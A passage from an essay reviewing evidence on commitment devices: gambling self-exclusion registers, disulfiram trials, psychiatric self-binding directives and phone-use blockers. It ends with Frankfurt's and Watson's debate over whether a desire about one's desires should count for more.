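A randomized trial avoids these problems, though the best-known one tested something much milder than a year on a register. Caillon and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned at-risk online gamblers either to be excluded from gambling sites for seven days or to carry on as usual. The exclusion had no clear short-term effect on how much time or money they spent gambling, but two months later the excluded group did better on some measures of craving and of mistaken beliefs about gambling. The trial was small, and researchers assigned the week's break to people who were willing to take one, so it doesn't show what happens when people decide for themselves that they have to stop.

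### What a breach says about the original request

Suppose the woman on the register bets at a foreign casino site four months into her exclusion. She may have given in while still wanting to stop, she may have changed her mind, or she may not have fully meant to stop when she signed up.

Some of the Swedish evidence is consistent with breaches being relapses. Among self-excluders who had gambled during an exclusion, 89% were problem gamblers or at moderate risk, compared with 69% of those who had not. They were also more likely to report mental health problems. One would expect the opposite if most breaches came from people who had decided that their gambling was harmless. But the questionnaire covers gambling and its consequences, so gambling during an exclusion could itself explain part of the difference in scores.

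Many users also want the loopholes closed. One man told Tjernberg and colleagues that an exclusion should apply to everything, "because the brain will always find a way otherwise." In the ORIMA survey, 18% of registrants wanted BetStop to cover more kinds of gambling, including betting in person and illegal offshore sites. Someone who was glad to have found a way around her exclusion would be unlikely to ask the government to block it. But the survey does not show how many of these people had used an illegal offshore site themselves.

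A change of mind is easier to detect where people can leave a register early. After three months on BetStop, someone who no longer wants to be excluded can see a doctor, sign the declaration and bet legally about a week later. If they stay on the register and bet offshore instead, on most days they may still want to be excluded, or they may just have found that opening an offshore account is quicker than seeing a doctor. In Sweden, nobody can leave early, so people who have changed their minds have to gamble in the same ways as people who have relapsed.

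Some evidence suggests that a few people never meant to be stopped. Several betting companies told Eccles about customers who had put incorrect details on the register so that it wouldn't recognize them. These customers then placed bets, tried to collect if they won, and cited their exclusion to try to cancel the bets if they lost. The accounts come from companies that would have to refund the money, and Eccles does not say how many such cases there were. Still, they make complaints about being allowed to bet harder to interpret. A woman who complains after losing A$5,000 may be upset that the register didn't block her, or she may want a refund. Reporting the failure after a win would be stronger evidence that she wanted to be stopped.

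If someone self-excluded because a court or spouse required it, or as part of applying for debt settlement, then gambling on a foreign site may reflect a preference they had all along. A breach by someone who joined on her own, after months of trying to stop, is more likely to be a relapse. The breaches look identical, so a value learner would need to know why each person self-excluded.

A breach can also mean that the gambler chose too weak a barrier, as many of the savers John studied seem to have done. Someone who joins BetStop but forgets about offshore sites, or assumes she will never look for one, makes a similar mistake. One of the Swedish participants said that, for this reason, the register gives some people a false sense of security.

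### What people do when they could leave

About 2% of BetStop users, or roughly 1,100 people, had cancelled their exclusions by December 2025. The operator had expected fewer cancellations, and found that people with longer exclusions were more likely to cancel. Even so, at least nine in ten people who had chosen a lifetime exclusion were still on the register, although most had been there long enough to leave. Lifetime exclusions made up 38% of all registrations, or about 20,000, and somewhat more than 56% of active ones, or over 19,000.

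Staying excluded requires no action, while cancelling takes an appointment, a declaration and a week's wait. Some people who no longer care about their exclusion will never get around to cancelling it, and others can gamble on foreign sites without cancelling. The low cancellation rate still shows that few excluded people wanted to bet legally badly enough to go through the process.

Renewals are better evidence because people have to do something to stay excluded. By the time of Eccles's review, more than 4,000 people had extended their exclusions, a third of them for life. More than 5,800 had excluded themselves again after a first exclusion ended. About 19,000 exclusions had ended by then, so something like a quarter of the people who could return to the register did. They knew what exclusion was like, and many had presumably been gambling again in the meantime. Under the rule Beshears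 and colleagues proposed, their second request should therefore count for more than their first.

The people who did not sign up again are harder to classify. Some may have stopped gambling and no longer needed the register. Others may have gone back to betting and been content with it, and others may have wrongly believed that they could now control themselves. Betting companies say that many people who choose a three-month exclusion return to gambling afterward. These people asked to be kept out for only three months, so their return neither breaches the exclusion nor contradicts their original request.

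People who return to gambling after self-exclusion may be responding partly to marketing. One company emailed gambling promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended. The new law bans sending former registrants such direct offers for three months, which should make a decision to start betting again somewhat better evidence of what the person wants.

Gamstop, the UK's self-exclusion register, added an automatic renewal option in late 2024. By the end of 2025, more than half of the people taking its five-year exclusion had selected it, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*. This shows that many of them were thinking more than five years ahead. But people who select renewal on the day they join make both choices in the same state of mind, so the second is not independent evidence of what they want.

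Repeated self-exclusion can also mean repeated returns to gambling. Eleven of the 15 people in the Swedish interviews had excluded themselves at least twice, and ACMA has seen Australians come to serious harm by going on and off BetStop. A woman who joins every January and bets every summer keeps renewing her wish to stop and then letting it lapse. If she signs up for longer each time, she has probably concluded that the shorter exclusions weren't enough. If she keeps choosing three months, she may only want a break from gambling.

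## Clinical evidence from disulfiram and psychiatric self-binding directives

A gambler who joins BetStop decides once and stays excluded for months unless she acts to get out, while a drinker who takes disulfiram has to decide again every time a tablet is due. Some psychiatric patients go further than either and sign directives that ask doctors to treat them later even if they refuse.

### How disulfiram deters drinking

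The body turns alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and an enzyme then turns the acetaldehyde into harmless acetate. Disulfiram blocks that enzyme, so if the patient drinks, acetaldehyde builds up and causes flushing, a racing heart, nausea and vomiting. The effect wears off only as the body makes new enzyme, so alcohol can still make the patient ill for several days after the last tablet, and sometimes for up to two weeks.

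A man who takes a disulfiram tablet on Monday makes drinking on Friday unattractive too, because alcohol would still make him ill. This penalty suits someone with present bias because it comes soon after the first drink, so he doesn't discount it as he would a later penalty.

Most of disulfiram's effect seems to come from expecting the illness, since a patient who believes the warning has no reason to test it. This makes the drug hard to study in a blinded trial, where patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. All of them have been warned that alcohol may make them sick, so they all have the same reason to stay sober. The trial can show only whether the drug has an effect beyond that of the warning. Patients can also find out which pill they have by taking a small drink.

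### What the trials found

Fuller and colleagues published the largest trial in 1986. They randomly assigned 605 alcohol-dependent men at US Veterans Administration medical centers to one of three groups for a year. One group took 250 mg of disulfiram a day. Another was also told it was getting disulfiram but took 1 mg, too little to cause a reaction. The third took a vitamin and knew it wasn't getting disulfiram.

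About 19% of the men on the full dose of disulfiram stayed abstinent throughout, the same share as in the other two groups taken together. The 1 mg group's similar result is unsurprising, because those men had been given the same warning as the full-dose group. But the men on the vitamin knew they could drink safely, so they should have done worse if the threat of illness worked.

*Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) attributes the trial's result to poor adherence. Only about 20% of the 577 men who completed the trial took their tablets as directed. If adherence was about as low in the full-dose group, most of those men could have drunk without getting sick, at least some of the time. The one sign of a benefit was that, among a subset of cooperative patients who drank, those on the full dose reported fewer drinking days.

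Skinner and colleagues combined this trial with 21 others published between 1973 and 2010, for a total of 2,414 patients. They measured, in standard deviations, the difference between patients on disulfiram and comparison groups. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Type of trial | Advantage of disulfiram | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 0.01 | −0.29 to 0.32 |
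| Open-label (patients knew what they were taking) | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
| Open-label, someone watched patients take it | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Open-label, patients took it unwatched | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |

One would expect this pattern if disulfiram works as a threat, but open-label trials also tend to favor a treatment for other reasons. Patients who know they are on the drug may underreport their drinking, and researchers who believe in it may record the results generously. Skinner and colleagues regard blinded trials as useless for this drug. That is fair as far as the threat is concerned, but without blinding, nothing rules out these biases. The trials were also weak in other ways, since none met more than four of six standard quality criteria and six trials met none.

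In *Disulfiram Treatment of Alcoholism*, Chick and colleagues (1992) assigned 126 outpatients to six months of disulfiram or vitamin C, with doses supervised by a nominated informant. The patients knew what they were taking, but the assessor who judged their drinking did not, which reduced one source of bias. By the assessor's estimate, patients on disulfiram gained 100 days of abstinence and those on the vitamin gained 69. Some other supervised trials reported larger differences. In five Indian trials by De Sousa and various colleagues, 79% to 90% of patients succeeded on disulfiram, against 42% to 56% on other drugs. De Sousa's group produced so many of the supervised trials that the estimate of 0.82 depends heavily on their work.

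Supervision might also help by itself, because someone takes an interest in the patient every day. Skinner and colleagues checked this with ten trials in which both groups were supervised, and disulfiram did better in eight of them, so supervision alone doesn't explain the whole effect. How much supervision adds is less certain, because the supervised and unsupervised trials differed in many other ways.

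### What stopping the tablets shows

Present bias can lead a patient to skip a disulfiram tablet just as it can lead him to drink, so stopping the drug doesn't necessarily mean he has decided that he wants to drink. Suppose that Friday's drink, like the bet in the gambling example, brings 10 units of pleasure at the time and 15 of harm later, and that his β is also 0.6. On Monday, the pleasure and harm are both in the future, so preventing the drink is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3 units to him. If taking the tablet that day means 4 units of discomfort, from side effects and dread of what he is giving up, he skips it. A week earlier, the discomfort was in the future too and counted for only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 units, so he intended to take the tablet.

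He may also stop taking the tablet without expecting to drink. If he is partially naive, he may predict that he will turn the drink down on Friday even without the tablet, so taking it seems a pointless nuisance. Other patients forget, or feel unwell on the drug. In the trials that Skinner and colleagues combined, patients on disulfiram had adverse events at about 1.4 times the rate of those in comparison groups.

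A man who stops taking disulfiram so that he can drink at a wedding in ten days has more clearly changed his mind, because he weighed the pleasure and the harm while both were still some way off, much as Strotz recommended. But even he may have been tempted by the prospect of drinking, just as a menu that included betting tempted Noor's gambler.

Supervision makes skipping the tablet less attractive. If the man's wife watches him take it, and refusing in front of her would cause him 2 units of immediate embarrassment, taking it leaves him at 3 − 4 = −1 and skipping it leaves him at −2. He therefore takes it, though he could still refuse. If he asked her to watch, that is better evidence of what he wants than accepting a prescription, because he gave up an easy way to stop in secret. If she made supervision a condition of staying with him, his agreement may show mainly that he wants to stay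 married.

An article on MDedge notes that people who agree to take disulfiram and keep taking it are generally highly motivated, and so tend to do better. The review *Pharmacoprophylaxis of alcohol dependence* lists high motivation and contact with Alcoholics Anonymous among the signs that a patient will do well on the drug. Adherence is therefore a fairly good sign that a patient wants to stop drinking, but poor evidence that the drug caused the patient's sobriety.

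Some patients want disulfiram. In a Danish trial by Ulrichsen and colleagues, 158 patients declined to take part, 63 of them because they wanted the drug and would not risk being assigned to go without it. Politeness may explain why some people accept a researcher's offer, but it doesn't explain these 63 refusals. Because 158 patients declined, the trial had only 39 participants, who were probably less motivated than average, and it found no clear difference between the groups.

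### Making alcohol less rewarding

Naltrexone, another drug for alcohol dependence, makes drinking less pleasurable by blocking the brain's opioid receptors. It doesn't cause the reaction to alcohol that disulfiram does. In the example, if naltrexone cut the pleasure of the drink from 10 units to 8, the drink would be worth 8 − 9 = −1 on Friday and the man would turn it down. Disulfiram would keep the pleasure at 10 units but add a penalty for drinking.

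Someone who asks for disulfiram therefore wants drinking ruled out for the next few days, whereas someone who asks for naltrexone may only want to drink less. Because naltrexone also makes alcohol itself less appealing, a request for it may come closer to a second-order preference, although a patient could also see it as a practical way to save money or protect his liver.

Skinner and colleagues found that disulfiram outperformed naltrexone by 0.77 standard deviations in nine trials. The trial conditions favored disulfiram because patients knew which drug they were taking and, in most of the trials, someone made sure they took it. The result may not hold for people who take disulfiram unsupervised.

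### Asking in advance to be overruled

Nobody can force a patient at home to take disulfiram. A self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, goes further by letting a psychiatric patient consent in advance to being admitted to hospital or treated against her will in a later crisis. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, it differs from ordinary advance directives partly because she can't revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

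These directives suit people with bipolar disorder particularly well, because many have severe episodes of mania or depression and recover in between. During an episode, a person may refuse treatment they would have wanted a month earlier. People who have been through several episodes know what they are like.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 respondents diagnosed with bipolar disorder, 77% thought it was a good idea for a person to be able to have her care plan respected even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. Among the 565 whose reasons the researchers examined, 82% were in favor, partly because undecided respondents seldom explained their answers.

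Among those in favor of self-binding directives, 89% said that their thinking was distorted when they were ill. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treated sooner. Some saw the directive as a way to have control, and one wrote, "It gives back the power to me." About a third of the 565 respondents had been detained under mental health law. The share was somewhat higher among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%), so people who had been detained were not noticeably more hostile to the directives.

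Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, 26 thought that their wishes during an episode were valid too, and 26 objected that overruling them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One enjoyed being manic and got important things done that would have been impossible in a hospital. The real harm came from this person's depressions, but psychiatrists would probably press for a directive that covered both mania and depression. Others, including many of the undecided, worried that a directive would go out of date.

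The survey probably overstates support. Only about 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed it or a parallel version for carers, and the question began by saying that some people think self-binding statements are a good idea. It also asked about respecting a care plan without mentioning force. Agreeing that something is a good idea doesn't commit a person to it, and van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that a smaller share of the same respondents, 69%, favored having a self-binding clause in their own directive. People in a severe episode are also unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire, so the answers mostly show what people want when they are well.

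Patients' later opinions are a better test. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients came to consider their involuntary treatment justified. But most of these patients had not asked for it in advance.

### Directives under Dutch law

The Netherlands has had legal rules for self-binding directives since 2008 and revised them in 2020. The government told the Dutch Senate that a directive would let doctors step in sooner than they ordinarily could, since they could treat a patient by force only if she was dangerous to herself or others (Eerste Kamer (2006)). It also expected directives to influence patients outside the hospital, because a patient would know what would happen if she broke the agreement. This is much like how disulfiram works. A policy expert told van Melle and colleagues that for some people, just having a directive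 had been enough to keep them in voluntary treatment.

A patient must be at least 16 and write the directive with the professional who treats her. An independent physician checks that she has decision-making capacity, which BetStop never does. She must describe the situations in which the directive should apply, the treatment she wants, how long it may last and when the document expires, as Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) explain in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. To change or revoke the directive, she must meet the same conditions as when she made it. Before anyone can treat her by force under it, another independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must approve.

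German law makes advance directives easy to revoke, but they are mainly a way to refuse treatment. A refusal is binding even if the patient has been committed to a hospital. Gloeckler and colleagues think informal revocation makes sense there, since a patient who changes her mind is accepting care. Under a Dutch self-binding directive, a patient who changes her mind is refusing care she asked for earlier, and the directive would be useless if she could cancel it in a crisis.

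Few Dutch patients have signed a self-binding directive. Van Melle and colleagues found only seven to interview, along with 13 professionals and one policy expert. Many professionals don't know about directives or don't have time to help write them, so the low number doesn't show that patients dislike the idea. One patient was shocked to learn that the option had existed for years. The interviewees mostly approved of directives, as one would expect of people who had chosen to have or support them.

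One of the patients had been revising her directive as she learned more from each episode, adding the medicines she liked and those she didn't. Like a gambler who renews her exclusion after living under it, she is judging from experience, so her view is better evidence than that of someone considering the idea for the first time. But this is one case, and none of these studies compared outcomes for patients with and without directives.

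The directives often failed in practice. One woman's directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but the hospital ward didn't hear about it for a week. Another patient's sister called and correctly reported that things were going wrong, but staff replied that they had seen nothing the day before. Going to court is also slow. A comparison of three European countries, also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that legal authorization in the Netherlands can take four weeks or more, while a patient can deteriorate within days.

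An official evaluation in 2022 concluded that the current law had not yet met its goals. The government has since drafted changes that would simplify procedures and adjust the self-binding directive and related tools, as set out in its explanatory memorandum, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*.

### How capacity decides which instruction holds

When a patient refuses treatment that she requested in her directive, someone has to decide which instruction to follow. That decision usually depends on whether she has decision-making capacity, meaning that she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to use it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Clinicians are supposed to assess how she decides, not whether they agree with her. She may well have capacity if she refuses a drug because it makes her hands shake, but she may not if she refuses it because she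 believes she can no longer fall ill.

If a patient has capacity, her present refusal normally takes priority over her earlier directive. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on brain implants, notes that advance directives generally don't bind a competent person who has changed her mind. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) reports that Dutch law also requires staff to respect a patient's wishes unless she lacks capacity, her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others.

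This creates a problem for directives meant to allow early treatment. Suppose a woman's directive asks for admission when she starts sleeping three hours a night and spending heavily. She may still understand her situation then and be able to weigh a decision, in which case admitting her against her will would overrule a competent person. But if doctors wait until she clearly lacks capacity, they may act later than she wanted.

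Gergel and colleagues think the problem may be smaller than it looks, because most of their respondents described a distinct shift in their thinking when they became severely ill. Only 12 of the 565 worried that a directive might be used while the person still had capacity. But people describing past episodes usually know how they turned out, and the shift may be much harder to see as it happens. A Dutch patient whose directive allowed for "a bit of excitement" said it was hard to tell when normal excitement was turning into something worse.

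To rely less on capacity, some researchers have proposed following the directive whether or not the patient has capacity, acting on the level of risk, or giving priority to her long-term values. The case for these proposals depends partly on whether her earlier self deserves more authority than her later one. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish capacity assessments and involuntary treatment, but it also supports people's right to plan ahead, which is what the supporters in the survey wanted to do.

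A capacity test wouldn't settle most conflicts over gambling or drinking. The woman who tries to log in on a Friday would probably pass, because she usually understands what a bet is and what she could lose. The man who has stopped taking his disulfiram would probably pass too, because he knows he will soon be able to drink. A bookmaker can still turn the woman away, because refusing a bet requires much less justification than forcing treatment on someone, but the man's doctor would have no grounds to make him take the next tablet.

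## Usage data from website and app blockers

An app that limits screen time records the limit a user set, when she overrode it and what she opened next, so researchers don't have to rely on her own account. They mostly learn about breached gambling exclusions and skipped pills from the gamblers and patients, who may forget or lie. But the stakes are lower with screen time than with gambling or drinking.

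### A randomized trial of phone limits

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the most detailed study of this kind, recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through ads that didn't reveal its subject. For several months in 2020, an app called Phone Dashboard checked every five seconds which app was open. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the 1,933 people in the final sample used these for an average of 153 minutes a day.

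A random 60% of participants could also set a daily limit for each app. A survey encouraged them to choose limits that matched how much they ideally wanted to use their phones, but they didn't have to set any. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard blocked the app. Most people could then "snooze" the limit to get more minutes after a randomly assigned wait of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, but a fifth of the group couldn't snooze at all. Anyone could turn the limits off for good, but only about 4% did.

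About 89% of the group set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Over 12 weeks, people with access to limits used the six apps for 22 minutes less a day than people without it, a reduction of 16%. In the final week, the difference was still 19 minutes. But 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, so total phone time fell by only about 10 minutes a day. That might satisfy someone who wanted to get away from Facebook, but not someone who wanted to put her phone down.

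After three weeks with the limits, participants said how much money they would give up to keep them for three more weeks. The average was $4.20, and 58% would give up some money. Answers could range from −$1 to $20, so careless ones probably raised the average. But the participants had already used the limits they were valuing, unlike the gym members, who accepted an unfamiliar contract.

People who set tighter limits also tended to want to change. According to the online appendix to *Digital Addiction*, the tightness of a person's limits correlated at 0.47 with her behavior change premium, the measure that barely predicted who accepted the gym contracts. Tightness correlated more weakly, at a little over 0.2, with a questionnaire on phone addiction and with the wish to use the phone less. Mistaken take-up is therefore a less likely explanation for the limits than for the gym contracts.

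### How much use comes from self-control problems

Allcott and colleagues also offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes less a day during that period, 19 minutes less a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less a day in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use of these apps is partly habit, so using them less now makes people want them less later.

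The researchers used this result to estimate what would happen if people had no self-control problems. They assumed that the limits removed those problems completely, so the reduction in the first three weeks, 24.3 minutes a day, measures their direct effect. In their model, each minute less in one three-week period reduces use by about 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those later reductions weaken the habit further, so the long-run effect is

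24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of the original 153 minutes. The calculation is conservative in one way, because people who snoozed their limits were evidently still giving in to some temptation. But if the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as the habit weakened, and it shrank slightly. The 31% figure is an extrapolation that fits the data imperfectly, unlike the 16% reduction, which was measured.

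Participants also differed widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, and that the limits would probably have had less effect without the survey that helped people choose them.

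### Limits in games, at work and in class

People used limits less when an online game offered them. *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing* (Acland and Chow, 2018) reports a field experiment in which only about 25% of players used a tool to restrict their own play. Those who did had played longer and more often beforehand, whereas the grocery customers who bound themselves were less likely to have changed their orders. Offering the tool made sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but people kept playing the game for 5.5% more weeks. These figures imply that total play fell by only about 4%. Acland and Chow suggest that the limits may have made the game more rewarding. If so, some players may have wanted to play in moderation rather than quit.

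Blocking distractions at work can help people who wouldn't choose to block them. Ek and Samahita's *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (2022) describes a trial by Marotta and Acquisti of an app that blocked certain social media sites. People who had to use the app became more productive and earned more. Among people who could choose, only a minority used it, and offering it had no effect. Those who declined may have valued the breaks more than the money, so the gain in earnings doesn't show that they made a mistake.

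Ek and Samahita's experiment tested whether people know how much a blocker is worth to them. Participants earned 50 cents for each row of blurry Greek letters they transcribed correctly, while YouTube videos appeared on the screen. Beforehand, they could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed, and 40% offered something. Even a $1 offer had only a 50% chance of success, so most of these people had to work with the videos anyway. Among everyone who faced the videos, 19% had offered more than the earnings they went on to lose, and 48% had offered less. In money alone, people who had offered too little lost nearly five times as much in total as people who had offered too much. A low offer for a blocker is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't need one.

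A blocker can also have drawbacks that its log doesn't show. In a classroom field experiment with the phone app Pocket Points, the economist Lusher and co-authors found signs that students who used the app got better grades but spent less time studying outside class. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which blocking distractions at work helped people with low self-control to focus but caused stress for people with high self-control.

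### Who installs a blocker

Most people who think they use their phones too much don't install an app to limit their use. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) reports a survey in which 69.7% of participants felt that they overused their phones, but only 20.2% had ever tried such an app. Many didn't know these apps existed, and the main reason others gave for not trying one was that they didn't want restrictions. Former users called the apps annoying and impractical. People who say they use their phones too much therefore don't necessarily want to be restricted.

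People who install a blocker are unusual, so their logs are a poor guide to everyone else. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of app activity, draws three of its four datasets from a commercial app for managing phone use, and warns that many of that app's users were already motivated to cut back. Allcott and colleagues instead excluded people who already used a limiting app, about 5% of their initial sample. They therefore learned how people respond when researchers offer them a limit and help them set it, but not how people behave when they seek one out themselves.

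### How people choose strictness

Apple's Screen Time lets users dismiss a limit with a tap, while the desktop program Freedom can block a website with no way to override it. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) explains that people easily get around weak limits, but strict ones often frustrate them so much that they abandon the tool. A strict blocker may therefore record few overrides partly because the people who would have overridden it have uninstalled it.

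Lukoff and colleagues also describe earlier research on HabitLab, a tool that offered obstacles of varying difficulty. Users tended to start with hard obstacles and gradually move to easier ones, but they never stopped hoping to return to the hard ones. They may have learned that the hard settings didn't suit them, or they may have kept putting off the return, like the gambler in Noor's model who always plans to join the register the week after next.

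The SwitchTube study tested a very soft commitment. In it, 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube spent a week with each of three versions of an app for watching its videos. The Explore version opened with endless recommendations and played the next video automatically. The Focus version opened on a search box, with no recommendations or autoplay. The Switch version let people move between the two whenever they liked, so only their own choice kept them in Focus.

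People changed modes a median of 8.5 times during the week with Switch, and their explanations suggest that they weren't usually giving up on their goals. Some used Focus for a particular task and Explore for entertainment. Others searched for one video in Focus, watched it and then turned on Explore to see related ones. Counting every move to Explore as a lapse would therefore have misclassified many of them. On a seven-point scale, people's median rating of how in control they felt was 5.4 with Switch, 5.0 with Focus and 4.1 with Explore. The difference between Switch and Focus could be due to chance, and everyone used Switch last, when they already knew both modes.

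People may not prefer the interruption that stops them fastest. Meinhardt and colleagues followed 104 people for a week and interrupted them once they had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes. A pop-up suggesting a break stopped them sooner than a gradually fading picture or a phone that vibrated more and more. But people who didn't stop at once quickly came to like the pop-up less, while their opinion of the fading picture held steady.

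### Which use people regret

Time spent is a poor measure of regret. People in the SwitchTube study spent a median of 145 minutes in the app during the Focus week and 117 during the Explore week, although they felt more in control with Focus. In a larger survey of 606 YouTube users by the same researchers, only 37% of the goals people mentioned were about spending less time, while about half were about watching different things, such as more educational videos.

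*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tracked 17 people's phone use for a week. An app took a screenshot every five seconds and asked participants why they were using their phones. A language model classified the social media activity in 34,313 of the screenshots. Each evening, participants reviewed their day and marked the sessions they regretted. They regretted social media more than other phone use, and regretted sessions they had started without a purpose most of all. Within social media, they were most likely to regret reading comments and looking at posts that an algorithm had recommended.

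The sample is small, and regret felt in the evening may not last. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people regret actions more in the short term and inaction more in the long term. Someone annoyed tonight about an hour of scrolling may hardly remember it next year, but she may regret losing touch with a friend she used to message.

### What an override can mean

People override limits for good reasons as well as bad ones. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) notes that people override them when a notification seems important or when they fear missing out. The first may correct a limit that didn't allow for a work message or an emergency, while the second is closer to giving in to temptation. But someone who fears missing out may convince herself that a message is important.

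When users snoozed a limit, Phone Dashboard had them enter how many more minutes they wanted but not why, and it didn't record what they looked at. Suppose two women each limit Instagram to 30 minutes a day, and both snooze the limit for 15 minutes at nine one evening, one because she has a message from her manager about tomorrow's shift and the other because she wants to keep watching videos. The log would contain the same entry for both.

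Their later behavior provides some clues. If the first woman closes Instagram after two minutes, she probably had a specific reason to open it. If her manager writes every evening, she will probably raise her limit for the following days. Raising the limit is better evidence that it was badly set than snoozing is, because a higher limit tomorrow gives her no extra time tonight. If the other woman snoozes every evening but leaves the limit at 30 minutes, she seems to want the limit whenever the temptation is a day away.

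Many people in the trial by Allcott and colleagues behaved somewhat like the second woman. Their limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them. The actual reduction was far smaller, which the researchers attribute mainly to snoozing. Yet most people kept limits of this kind to the end. Inertia could explain some of that, since a limit stays in place until somebody changes it, and one that can be snoozed is little trouble to keep.

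Making people wait before a snooze begins might help separate the two kinds of override, because a passing urge should often fade within 20 minutes. But a long wait would also deter someone with an urgent message, who might use a laptop instead. Allcott and colleagues assigned the waits at random, so the effects of different waits can be compared, but they left that comparison for a separate paper.

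Even a record of everything on the screen wouldn't always show what someone wanted. In the study by Guo and colleagues, participants who opened social media to communicate with someone ended up doing something else there more than 60% of the time. The woman who snoozes her limit to answer her manager may still be watching videos at ten. Someone who watches videos after an exhausting shift may have reasonably decided she needed a rest. People interviewed for *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) complained that time limits couldn't distinguish the use they found meaningful from the use they regretted.

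The alternative is to ask people directly. Zheng and Choe (2026) did this in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, using an app that interrupted 37 people up to 16 times a day for at least two weeks. Participants rated what they should do with their phones at that moment, from 1 for "stop" to 10 for "continue." The app also recorded how long they carried on, so the researchers could identify sessions that people thought they should end but didn't. They also had a record of the apps used and the number of taps and scrolls each minute, but they still had to interview 19 participants to learn what had happened in sessions where answers and behavior diverged.

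Zheng and Choe recruited only people who said they wanted to reduce excessive phone use. They excluded five participants who gave 10 as their answer more than 95% of the time, because this seemed to contradict that stated wish. But a person can want to use her phone less and still think, each time, that this message or video is worth it. She could agree with nearly every override when she made it and still be unhappy with her total use at the end of the week.

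## Whether the binding choice has more authority than the behavior it blocks

A woman may approve of each extra ten minutes on her phone but regret the total. A fuller log wouldn't settle whether her approval should count for more than her regret, and the same is true of the gambler's record. People who side with the limit or the exclusion often say that it comes from a higher or more considered part of the person. They are right only if binding expresses a special kind of preference and there is a reason why that kind should take priority.

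### What kind of preference binding expresses

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, or would move her if she acted. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will. It is narrower than a second-order desire, which may be only a wish to have some desire. Anyone with a second-order volition must already have the first-order desire it favors. For example, a gambler who wants her wish to stay home to be what moves her on Friday must already wish to stay home.

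Her register entry is good evidence only that she wants to stay home, since wanting to keep her money would be reason enough to join. Even someone Frankfurt calls a wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, could join to keep his money, because he can still plan how to get what he wants.

People can even bind themselves against a desire they want to have. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, so he may make sure that he can't. An observer who saw only his precautions would think he wanted to be rid of the craving.

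Most commitment devices block or penalize an act without directly changing the desire for it. When a betting site turns the gambler away on Friday, she keeps her money, but she still wanted to bet enough to try. A man on disulfiram may stay sober because he fears vomiting, which isn't the motive he would have chosen. Naltrexone comes closer to changing the desire, since it makes drinking less pleasurable. Blocking an act for long enough may also weaken the desire for it, as the lasting effect of Allcott and colleagues' payments suggests.

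An observer could learn more by offering the gambler alternatives. If she would drop the exclusion for a guaranteed refund of her losses, she mainly wanted to avoid losing money. If she would take a pill to end the urge even when the register was certain to stop every bet, she more likely objects to the urge itself. But she might want the pill to spare herself the effort of resisting, like the first gambler in the example based on Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

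### Why a desire about desires should count for more

It may not matter whether the gambler's preference is first-order or second-order. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are also desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. The gambler could want not to act on her urge to bet, yet not care much about that want. If the second-order desire needs a third-order desire to support it, the third will need a fourth.

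Frankfurt anticipated this objection and answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, after which no further question about higher orders arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to go higher doesn't explain why the last desire is more her own than the others. Frankfurt also allows that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought about what is at stake. For example, a woman could decide after one quarrel that she never again wants to act on her wish to see her sister, and the decision could be unwise even though it is second-order.

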